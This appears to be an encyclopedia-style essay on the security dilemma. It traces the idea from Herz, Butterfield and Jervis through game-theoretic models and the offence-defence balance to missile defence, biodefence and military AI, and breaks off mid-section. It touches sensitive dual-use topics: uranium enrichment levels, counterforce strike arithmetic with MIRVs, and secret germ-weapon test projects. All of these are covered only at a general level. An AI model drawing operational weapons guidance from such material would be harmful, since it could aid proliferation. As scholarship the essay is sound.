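# The security dilemma in military AI and weapons of mass destruction: deterrence, secrecy and cooperation

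## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others, who respond in kind. A government that fears attack buys weapons. Its neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for and buy their own, and the first government may end up poorer and in more danger than when it started. This can happen even if none of them wants a war. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the first years of nuclear weapons and have used it since the early 1950s to explain arms races and the outbreak of wars, and to work out when rivals can stop arming. Researchers now also apply it to the military use of artificial intelligence (AI).

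### Anarchy and the origins of the idea

Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but there is no government above states to enforce the promises they make to each other. Scholars call this condition anarchy, though an anarchic world can be quite orderly. Two states that both want to disarm may sign a treaty in good faith, yet neither can appeal to an authority that would make the other comply. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) adds in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that governments cannot bind their successors. A state that is content with its borders today may have leaders with different ambitions in ten years.

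The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. His *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) describes groups that live side by side without belonging to any larger unit. Each worries that the others will attack or dominate it, and gathers power to protect itself from theirs. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which in turn threatens the first group. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the nuclear stand-off of his day as its extreme form.

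Herbert Butterfield, a British historian, arrived at nearly the same idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but started from psychology. Each side feels its own fear and knows that it means no harm, but it cannot feel the other's fear, so it takes the other's weapons as proof of bad intent. Butterfield traced this to human sinfulness more than to the lack of a world government. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, he saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

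In the definition that most later writers quote, Jervis says that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer "decrease the security of others". He contrasts this with private life, where householders can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

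Shiping Tang, a Chinese scholar of international relations, later tried to tidy up the concept. In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009) he drew eight features from the work of Butterfield, Herz and Jervis and held three of them to be necessary:

- anarchy;
- the absence of malign intentions on both sides;
- some accumulation of power, including the means to attack.

Tang treated the remaining five as consequences of the necessary elements or influences on their strength: uncertainty and fear, the spiral of reactions, the self-defeating character of some measures, the tragic results, and the material and psychological factors that make a dilemma mild or severe. If any necessary element is missing, he would not call the situation a security dilemma, however much the two sides fear each other.

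Most of the disagreement is over the second element. Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, separates a state's motives (what it wants) from its intentions (how it means to get it). On this account, a state that wants only safety but plans to seize a neighbour's land to get it has malign intentions. Jervis is more lenient. He explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly by its need for wartime supplies, and observes that even a state with no desire for territory might act in the same way if nobody could guarantee it access to supplies. He treats this as a problem of anarchy separate from the security dilemma, while Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, counts it as part of the dilemma. Tang's stricter rule prevents a conqueror from qualifying simply by claiming to be afraid. However, it obscures a practical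 difference between frightened and greedy expansionists, since a guarantee of supplies might remove the motive only of the frightened ones.

### Two games

Game theorists reduce the situation to a table of payoffs. Two states each choose once whether to restrain themselves or arm, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing, and the same table applies from its rival's side.

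| Game | The state's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arm | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Arm | 3 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. The same structure can apply to two states deciding whether to arm. Suppose that if its rival shows restraint, a state gets 5 points for arming and 3 for restraint, and that if its rival arms, it gets 1 for arming and 0 for restraint. Arming is better in either case, so both states arm and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if neither had armed. Trust does not help, because a state gains more from arming when it is certain its rival will show restraint (2 points) than when it is certain its rival will arm (1 point).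 This result holds for a single round, but repeated play changes the calculation.

The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well; if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. In this game, a state's best choice depends on what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to hold back should hold back too. At 60 per cent it should arm, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

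Jervis describes the prisoner's dilemma as containing both offensive and defensive reasons to arm. The offensive reason is that a state gets 5 if it arms while its rival is unarmed, compared with 3 if both show restraint. The defensive reason is that it gets 0 if it is caught unarmed, compared with 1 if both arm. The stag hunt has no offensive reason, because arming alone yields 3 and mutual restraint yields 4. The only reason left to arm is fear that the other state will, which would leave an unarmed state with 0 instead of the 2 it would get by arming too. Restraint is still fragile, because each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Jervis points out that merely voicing a doubt can do damage, because a hunter who hears that his companions suspect him has a new reason to suspect them.

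How much trust a state needs depends mostly on what happens to it if that trust is misplaced. If the payoff for being the only side to show restraint rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the payoff drops to −4, a defeat the state might not survive, the threshold rises to 6/7. American officials who debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb were in effect arguing over this payoff. Opponents thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Jervis finds the same difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it took precautions that threatened smaller states by claiming a right to interfere in their affairs.

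Real planners sometimes leave out the possibility of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended that Britain build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side might. If mutual restraint is removed as a possible outcome of the stag hunt, building is the better choice there too.

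The claim that both sides are worse off after arming than before needs more defence than it usually gets, since their weapons may cancel out. Jervis argues that the rival's response removes the security gained by the first build-up. Glaser objects that this returns the state to where it began and does not explain why it should end up worse off. The further loss could come from the expense of arming, from weapons that favour whoever strikes first, or from the build-up convincing each side that the other is more hostile than it had thought.

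It is also not always clear which game two states are playing. Glaser notes that a state that seeks only security may start to see value in expansion once it faces a greedy rival. Its preferences then change from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of his game-theorist colleagues object to this because payoffs are supposed to stay fixed whoever the opponent is. Even so, a government's best policy depends on what it believes about its rival.

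### Two models of the rival, and opposite advice

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, mutual fear drives the conflict. Each side arms for protection, mistakes the other's arming for aggression and arms further, so threats make matters worse and reassurance eases them. The usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor, and war comes when it doubts that its opponents will fight. Concessions convince it that its opponents are weak, so it demands more. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

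A government that misjudges a rival's motives does harm, either by being firm with a frightened state and confirming its fears, or by being generous to a greedy state and encouraging it. In discussing current policy, Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, which for the United States would mean building up its military advantages and communicating its resolve, but that if the rival is insecure, the government has to take the security dilemma into account.

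The two kinds of rival can behave alike. A state that arms after its neighbour does may be afraid, or it may be preserving its chances of conquest. Even with hindsight, people disagree about which kind a state was. Tang regards the years from about 1944 to 1948 as a classic spiral, in which US-Soviet relations steadily worsened, but denies that there was a security dilemma because he considers Stalin's Soviet Union a malign state. A historian who thinks Stalin mainly feared another invasion from the west would call the same events a security dilemma.

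Rivals can also be both greedy and afraid, and Glaser classifies states by both traits. Unilateral concessions to a greedy state that feels safe are always a mistake. If the greedy state feels insecure, a concession weakens the state making it but also removes some of the rival's reasons to attack, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

### Are real aggressors behind most arming?

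In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?* (1996), the American political scientist Randall Schweller disputes the starting point of the whole approach. He asks why states that want only to survive should feel threatened by one another, and argues that they would have nothing to fear in a world that had never known a predatory state. In his view, states mostly arm and form alliances in response to others that really do want to expand, and the neighbours of such a state face no dilemma because they need the weapons. The 1930s support his argument well, since Germany did want to expand and Britain and France rearmed too late.

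Glaser replies that the presence of a predatory state does not remove the dilemma. A greedy state may also be insecure, and a build-up that frightens it can give it a further motive for war. Glaser also disagrees with Alexander Wendt, who likewise uses predatory states to explain why anarchy becomes competitive. Glaser argues that uncertainty about motives is enough when combined with a security dilemma, because states arm themselves in case a neighbour is hostile.

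Glaser himself points out that this leaves a gap. Jervis had suggested that states cannot read motives from weapons and therefore assume the worst. But if weapons reveal nothing about motives, a rational state that sees its rival arm should think no worse of it than before, which leaves unexplained how two rational states could become hostile. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) explains this by what each state believes about the other's fears. For a spiral to start, one state need only think that the other may feel safe. If the other state arms anyway, greed becomes the more likely explanation.

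An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. A state playing the stag hunt thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is greedy and will arm whatever happens. It thinks a harmless rival would probably feel safe, and would arm out of fear only one time in ten. It therefore puts the chance of restraint at 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is above the threshold of two-thirds, and it holds back. Then the rival arms. Out of 100 such cases, 20 involve a greedy rival and 8 a harmless but frightened one, so the chance that this rival is greedy jumps to 20 in 28, or 71 per cent. The state now arms too, and becomes hostile. Had it understood that any harmless state in its rival's place would be afraid and would arm, it would still have needed weapons, but its estimate that the rival was greedy would have stayed at 20 per cent. Its arithmetic was correct, but it was misled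 by Butterfield's error, the failure to feel the other side's fear.

Kydd partly agrees with Schweller, though. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) he argued that states which seek only security can usually find ways to show it, for instance through acts of restraint that a greedy state would not risk, or through a democracy's open domestic debate, which a government cannot easily stage. If that is right, two such states should rarely end up at war, and a rivalry that survives many chances at reassurance is some evidence that one side wants more than safety. Tang similarly argues that a genuine security dilemma does not generally lead to war. Schweller's objection is therefore stronger for the great wars than for arms races, where two states can spend heavily and frighten each other for decades without either attacking. It is also weaker where restraint is dangerous or hard for a rival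 to observe, since a state can then prove little by it. How far that holds varies with technology, particularly with the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

### The weapons and technologies

In the games, arming can mean anything from building a railway to building a fleet. Describing the weapons and technologies of today's rivalries requires four terms.

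**Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)** are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Some official definitions add radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

**Military AI** is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, cyber operations, command or the control of weapons. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, used image recognition to pick out vehicles and people in drone video.

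**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. A frontier model is also military AI whenever an armed force uses it for one of the purposes above.

**Dual-use technology** has both civilian and military applications. For example, gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes of uranium, can make fuel for power stations, in which typically 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Operators can run the same machines for longer or connect them differently to raise that share to the level bomb designers prefer, about 90 per cent.

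## Offence, defence and whether they can be told apart

How much a state's precautions frighten its neighbours depends on what it buys. Jervis reduces this to two variables, the offence–defence balance and distinguishability, by which he means how easily an observer can tell an offensive weapon or deployment from a defensive one. (Later writers on arms control also use the word for telling military uses from civilian ones.) When the defence has the advantage, a build-up adds more to one side's safety than it takes from the other's. If observers can also tell offensive and defensive postures apart, the dilemma nearly disappears, because a state can buy protection that threatens nobody.

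### Four worlds

The balance between offence and defence raises two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough and one state adds $100 million of forces, its rival restores its safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.50, the first $100 million leads to $150 million and then to $225 million, and the race continues until one state runs out of money.

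The second question is whether striking first with existing forces gives an advantage. If it does, two governments that both want peace may still go to war in a crisis, because the one that waits would be hit first. Crisis stability is strategists' term for the absence of strong pressure to strike first. Jervis points out that it depends on where a weapon is vulnerable. A bomber's vulnerability on the runway gives an enemy a reason to strike first, but its vulnerability in flight does not.

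Geography matters as much as technology. Oceans, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker and give the defender time. Russia adopted a broader railway gauge than its neighbours, which would have made it harder for an invader to supply its army in Russia, and for Russia to supply its own army if it invaded a neighbour.

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to sort weapons into offensive and defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons are plainly offensive or defensive even if the line between the two is blurred. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Forts cannot occupy foreign territory, and heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are most valuable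 to a state that plans to break through forts. But much depends on how a weapon is used. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield.

When offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get a warning when a rival starts buying weapons for attack. They can also agree to give up offensive weapons. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to doing this. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, so that neither could easily wage war in the other's home waters.

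The two variables together give four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors. *Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it* | A dilemma, but a milder one: both sides can be fairly safe at once. *Example: most of history, when fortresses stood alongside mobile armies* |
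| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; a state gets warning of it. *Example (hypothetical): both sides keep their nuclear missiles in submarines that the other can hunt down* | Doubly stable. *Example: both sides keep their nuclear missiles in submarines that nobody can find* |

Europe before 1914 could have been in the safest of Jervis's four worlds. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the armies had known it, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. But their commanders expected quick, easy victories like Bismarck's. After 1918 Britain and France expected the defence to dominate again, so they thought they could be relaxed about Germany. But Hitler wanted conquest, and his army looked for ways to overcome the stalemate of trench warfare. In both periods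 governments acted on what they believed about the balance between offence and defence, which makes it hard to predict wars from technology alone.

### Weapons that survive an attack

Jervis regards nuclear deterrence based on second-strike capability as equivalent to a world in which the defence dominates, although nuclear weapons seem to belong in the most dangerous world because nobody can stop a large missile attack. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. An enemy then gains nothing by attacking first, because the surviving missiles would destroy its cities. Both sides can have this capability at the same time, and it is cheap. When Jervis wrote, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1 per cent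 of its national product. Neither side has to respond quickly when the other builds more, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than trying to destroy it.

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offence and defence. A well-protected missile meant for enemy cities is defensive, because a government can credibly threaten to use it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Offensive systems are those that would let a state escape retaliation, such as warheads accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos, forces that hunt submarines, and missile defences for cities.

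When missiles are aimed at the other side's missiles, putting several warheads on each one can give both sides a strong reason to fire first, even if neither builds more missiles. In a hypothetical case, two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires them all destroys 800 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim has 200. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo, which takes only 667 missiles and destroys 960 silos. It still has 333 missiles, while its victim has 40.

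Submarines avoid this problem. One side's submarine-launched missiles are of little use against the other's, because submarines are hard to find. Each side can therefore build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. A state that wanted to show restraint could give up anti-submarine research, though Jervis concedes that it might need some to learn whether its own boats were safe. Navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping. If AI became good at finding submarines, neither side could keep building them without forcing the other to respond.

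Jervis's critics in the 1970s thought that the relative size of arsenals mattered even when retaliation was certain. They worried that allies might take a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness, or that the stronger side might fight a slow nuclear war, hitting a few bases at a time. Jervis answered that the United States could reduce both dangers by saying consistently that such ideas were mad. Public statements seem unlikely to have that much effect, and American governments of both parties kept buying accurate warheads.

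### Missile defence

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that a system for preventing attack could not be the cause of an arms race. That June the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade him that it could. By then the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that a second network, near Tallinn, was also a missile defence, though it was actually designed to shoot down aircraft. The United States responded with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. From 1970 it deployed them on new missiles that replaced older ones in existing silos and submarines, so its warheads multiplied while its missile force stayed the same size. This response put the Soviet missile force at risk, although the Moscow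 system protected only one city and the country's leaders.

The United States built MIRVs partly to overcome missile defences and partly because they gave the Air Force a cheap way to cover more targets. It kept deploying them after a treaty had removed most of the defences that had justified them. The Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the decade American officials were worrying about the safety of American silos.

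The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 rested on the idea, which Kosygin had rejected, that missile defences can be destabilising. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down within months of finishing it. Jervis reports that some arms controllers favoured defending missile fields but not cities, because defending missiles protects a country's ability to retaliate, while defending cities may tempt it to attack.

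A shield that would be useless in a full-scale war can still do this. Suppose the attacker in the example above also has a shield that can stop 100 warheads. It would make almost no difference against 3,000 warheads arriving together. But after a successful first strike the victim has only 40 missiles, with 120 warheads, and the shield would let through only 20. That would still be a catastrophe, but the victim's planners have to worry that the attacker will one day find it bearable, especially if their arsenal is small.

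The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush said he was concerned about small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and the United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but denied that it threatened Russia. But in a 2018 speech cited in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), he announced new delivery systems and presented them as a direct response to the withdrawal. The systems included a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo.

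Putin's choice of weapons supports his account but does not prove it, since governments often blame their rivals for weapons they wanted anyway. It would be odd for a country with hundreds of ballistic missiles to build a torpedo that can cross an ocean unless it expected those missiles to face defences. The glide vehicle goes back to Soviet work in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was planning missile defences in space.

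In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the whole country from missiles of every kind, with some interceptors in orbit. The first stage has narrower goals. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack intended to kill the country's leaders before they can order a response. Guetlein estimates that the programme will cost about $185 billion up to 2035, when a second stage is due. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

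In a joint statement in May 2025, the leaders of Russia and China called the programme deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive arms. That September Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic arsenals, for a year after it expired, but said Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space. In October he announced successful tests of the cruise missile and the torpedo. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Lamb and Grego warn that Russia could now quickly add warheads to its existing missiles. They also expect weapons that attack from partial orbits, more glide vehicles, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons aimed at the shield.

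China's conduct is harder to attribute to Golden Dome. It was already digging hundreds of new missile silos in 2021, and that year it also tested a glide vehicle that travelled partly around the globe. It may have been reacting to earlier American defences or to accurate American weapons in general, or pursuing its own growing ambitions. The United States justifies the shield by pointing to such weapons. In November 2026 the programme's deputy director said that the US military was developing advanced weapons and defences to counter a fast-growing Chinese and Russian missile threat, according to *中露、宇宙からの攻撃能力推進 米ゴールデンドーム計画副局長が警告* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper 世界日報.

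Critics call the shield both useless and dangerous. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* puts American spending on missile defence over seven decades at more than $500 billion and finds that no system has yet shown that it can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Lamb and Grego argue that the shield is still dangerous because rivals plan against what it might become as well as what it is. Such planning is reasonable, because missiles ordered today will still be in service decades from now. Trump's order also calls for ways to destroy missiles before launch. A Russian or Chinese planner would see that capability, combined with a shield, as preparation for the first strike in the example above.

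The narrower first stage eases this fear only partly. A defence against 20 North Korean missiles would not stop Russia from retaliating. But the War on the Rocks article estimates that a limited coercive strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and interceptors that could stop those could also stop much of what China had left after an American attack. Interceptors in orbit would have to hit missiles within minutes of launch, which leaves people little time to make decisions. An enemy would also have good reason to destroy them first in a crisis.

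### Biodefence

Nobody mistakes an interceptor for a nuclear missile. Research on dangerous pathogens is much harder to classify, even for someone standing in the laboratory.

On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects to assess what an enemy might do with germs. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. In another, a Pentagon agency assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether anyone would notice. The plant made only harmless bacteria. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had created, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

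The government described all of this as defensive, and there is little reason to doubt it, but some American officials had objected that a bomb was a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on germs for protective purposes, so whether such work is allowed depends largely on intentions that outsiders cannot see. American analysts would be very unlikely to conclude that the same three projects were harmless if they found them in Russia or Iran.

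Defensive and offensive work on biological weapons overlap because they need much of the same material and knowledge. Researchers need a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it, and they may also want an enemy's version to check that the vaccine protects against it. Officials preparing to respond to an attack need to know how bad it could be, and an attacker would want to know the same thing. A state planning to use a disease as a weapon would also want a vaccine, to protect its own troops. Jervis makes the same point about bulletproof vests, which are useful to criminals as well as police. Counting weapons or materials does not help much either. An observer can infer something about a state's plans from a thousand missiles, but a small stock of a pathogen can serve a vaccine laboratory or be the start of an arsenal.

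A government that tries to assess a threat can therefore help to create it. It imagines what weapons a rival might make, then makes some of them to test its own defences. If the rival finds out, it has grounds to do the same. Soviet scientists heard from their superiors that the United States had never given up its biological weapons, and this helped to justify a vast secret Soviet programme.

Weeks after the newspaper's report, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Spending on civilian biodefence rose from a few hundred million dollars a year to several billion, and many more laboratories began to work with dangerous agents. The Federal Bureau of Investigation later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, though a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the bureau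 was right, the defensive programme had created a danger with no foreign rival involved.

Giving up biodefence research would reassure rivals only if they could see that it had stopped, and it would leave a country knowing less about the attacks and natural epidemics it might face. Biodefence belongs in the row of Jervis's table where observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures. It is less clear whether offence or defence has the advantage, which is the table's other variable. Releasing a disease is generally easier than protecting a whole population from it, but the effects are so hard to control that disease is a poor means of conquest. The pressure to strike first is therefore weaker than with vulnerable missiles.

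### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jervis admitted that many cases are difficult to judge. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts first said that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defence, but after looking more closely they were no longer sure.

Jack Levy turned this difficulty into a general objection in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). Scholars had used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean the ease of taking territory, the features of particular weapons, relative cost or the incentive to strike first, and these need not coincide. Levy compared how scholars had classified past centuries and found little agreement about many of them. He judged the concept too vague to be of much use in theory.

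Keir Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2005) tested a common version of offence-defence theory, in which mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, against the cases of railways, modern artillery and rifles, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that it fit them poorly. Railways make armies more mobile, for example, but in 1914 they helped defenders more, because defenders could bring up reserves by train while the invaders had to march beyond the last usable station. Lieber also doubted that leaders chose war because of their beliefs about the offence-defence balance. In a later article on the First World War, he argued that German leaders expected a long and bloody struggle and went ahead because they wanted to dominate Europe. Historians still disagree about this, but if he is right, the war most often blamed on faith in the offensive may have had more to do with German ambition.

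Glaser and Kaufmann replied to the complaint about definitions in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to win, the balance is three to one. They measure the balance between a particular pair of states and assume that both use their forces as well as they can, so a commander's mistakes do not change it. Military planners already make similar estimates when they work out whether an attack would succeed.

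Glaser and Kaufmann's measure answers most of Levy's objections, at least for land war between two known armies, but it is a weaker answer to Lieber. By their measure the defence was strong in 1914, so anyone who blames the war on the offence-defence balance must add that leaders misread it. They may well have. But without separate evidence of what leaders thought, one can explain any war in a defensive period as a misreading, and no war can count against the theory.

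Scholars also disagree about whether an advantage for the offence is always bad. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the offence has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes large forces and any war is large. When the offence has an overwhelming advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and smaller in scale. That may not be reassuring with nuclear weapons, since a short war can still kill millions. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a dispute over the second variable, whether offence and defence can be told apart. Some scholars hope to read a state's intentions from the forces it chooses, while offensive realists think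 this is hopeless because of the incentives aggressors face.

### When both sides spend more

Most writers in this debate treat the offence-defence balance as fixed for a given period and its technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can shift because both sides invest more, even if their weapons stay the same.

Their first model is of an invasion. The attacker may strike at any of ten points along a front. It can use at most 10,000 soldiers at each point, and it loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the ten points.

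| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When two equal armies grow at the same rate, the attacker benefits first and then the defender. A small defending army leaves gaps, and a larger attacker can send more soldiers through them. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers everywhere, and the attacker cannot fit any more of its own into one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker will have found, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. This average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten.

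Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. Their example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting and the ship fires two at every missile. Then 9 per cent of the missiles get through. On average, slightly fewer than one missile reaches the ship in an attack of 10, but nine do in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires 200 interceptors. To reverse this trend, the defender would need enough interceptors to fill the sky, and they would start to get in one another's way long before that. Defending a country is a different problem from defending a ship, but if the same arithmetic applies, the United States could add two interceptors for every new Russian or Chinese missile and more warheads would still get through than before.

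These are simple models, and Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no firm conclusions from them about war and peace. But they expect growth of this sort to matter more in future, because copying software costs almost nothing and robots may become cheap to build in large numbers. They think growth would probably favour swarms of attacking drones at first. Whether defenders would later catch up depends on whether they could fill the air around a target with their own drones. This is more plausible than filling it with missiles, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

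## How military AI creates a security dilemma

Armed forces adopt AI for many reasons that have little to do with any particular enemy, such as sorting drone footage faster, moving supplies more cheaply or keeping soldiers out of danger. Rivals see only part of this activity, and several features of the technology encourage them to see it as a threat. The size of the resulting danger is uncertain. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, addresses the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He writes that the evidence to settle it does not yet exist, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear forces. For now, researchers rely on the record of older automated systems, engineering estimates and games.

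### Software that nobody can count

Outside observers cannot judge the quality of a drone's targeting program by looking at the drone, and the program's owner can replace it overnight. Ships are easier to monitor because analysts can count hulls in satellite photographs of a shipyard.

Suppose a state installs new software on 500 drones to spot an invasion force sooner. Its rival has already counted the drones and learns from speeches and budgets that they have been upgraded, but not how much they have improved. Underestimating the improvement could lose it a war, while overestimating it would waste money, so the rival's planners assume a large improvement and buy weapons to match. The first state knows that its software is mediocre, so it thinks it did nothing to provoke the build-up.

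*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues that as militaries rely more on software, their strength becomes harder to judge and miscalculation becomes more likely. It also considers whether AI used to analyse intelligence could instead make military power much more transparent. Both could be true, because software that counts tanks in satellite images does not help much in judging the other side's software.

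Software is hard to count. The argument that this leads governments to plan for the worst rests on an analogy with earlier weapons, but the analogy is a good one. Some American analysts misjudged the Soviet air defences near Tallinn even though they could photograph them. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) lists the perceived potential of AI among the things that matter for deterrence, whether or not the capability exists. If a government has already armed itself against an algorithm that didn't exist, the records that would show it are probably still secret.

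### Civilian models with military uses

A government may subsidise data centres only to make its country richer. But an army can use the same compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), as well as the models themselves. A rival that wants to be safe has to treat some of this civilian capacity as a military reserve.

The barriers between civilian and military use of AI can fall quickly. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for military planning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses of their models. By the end of 2024 all three had opened their models to American defence work.

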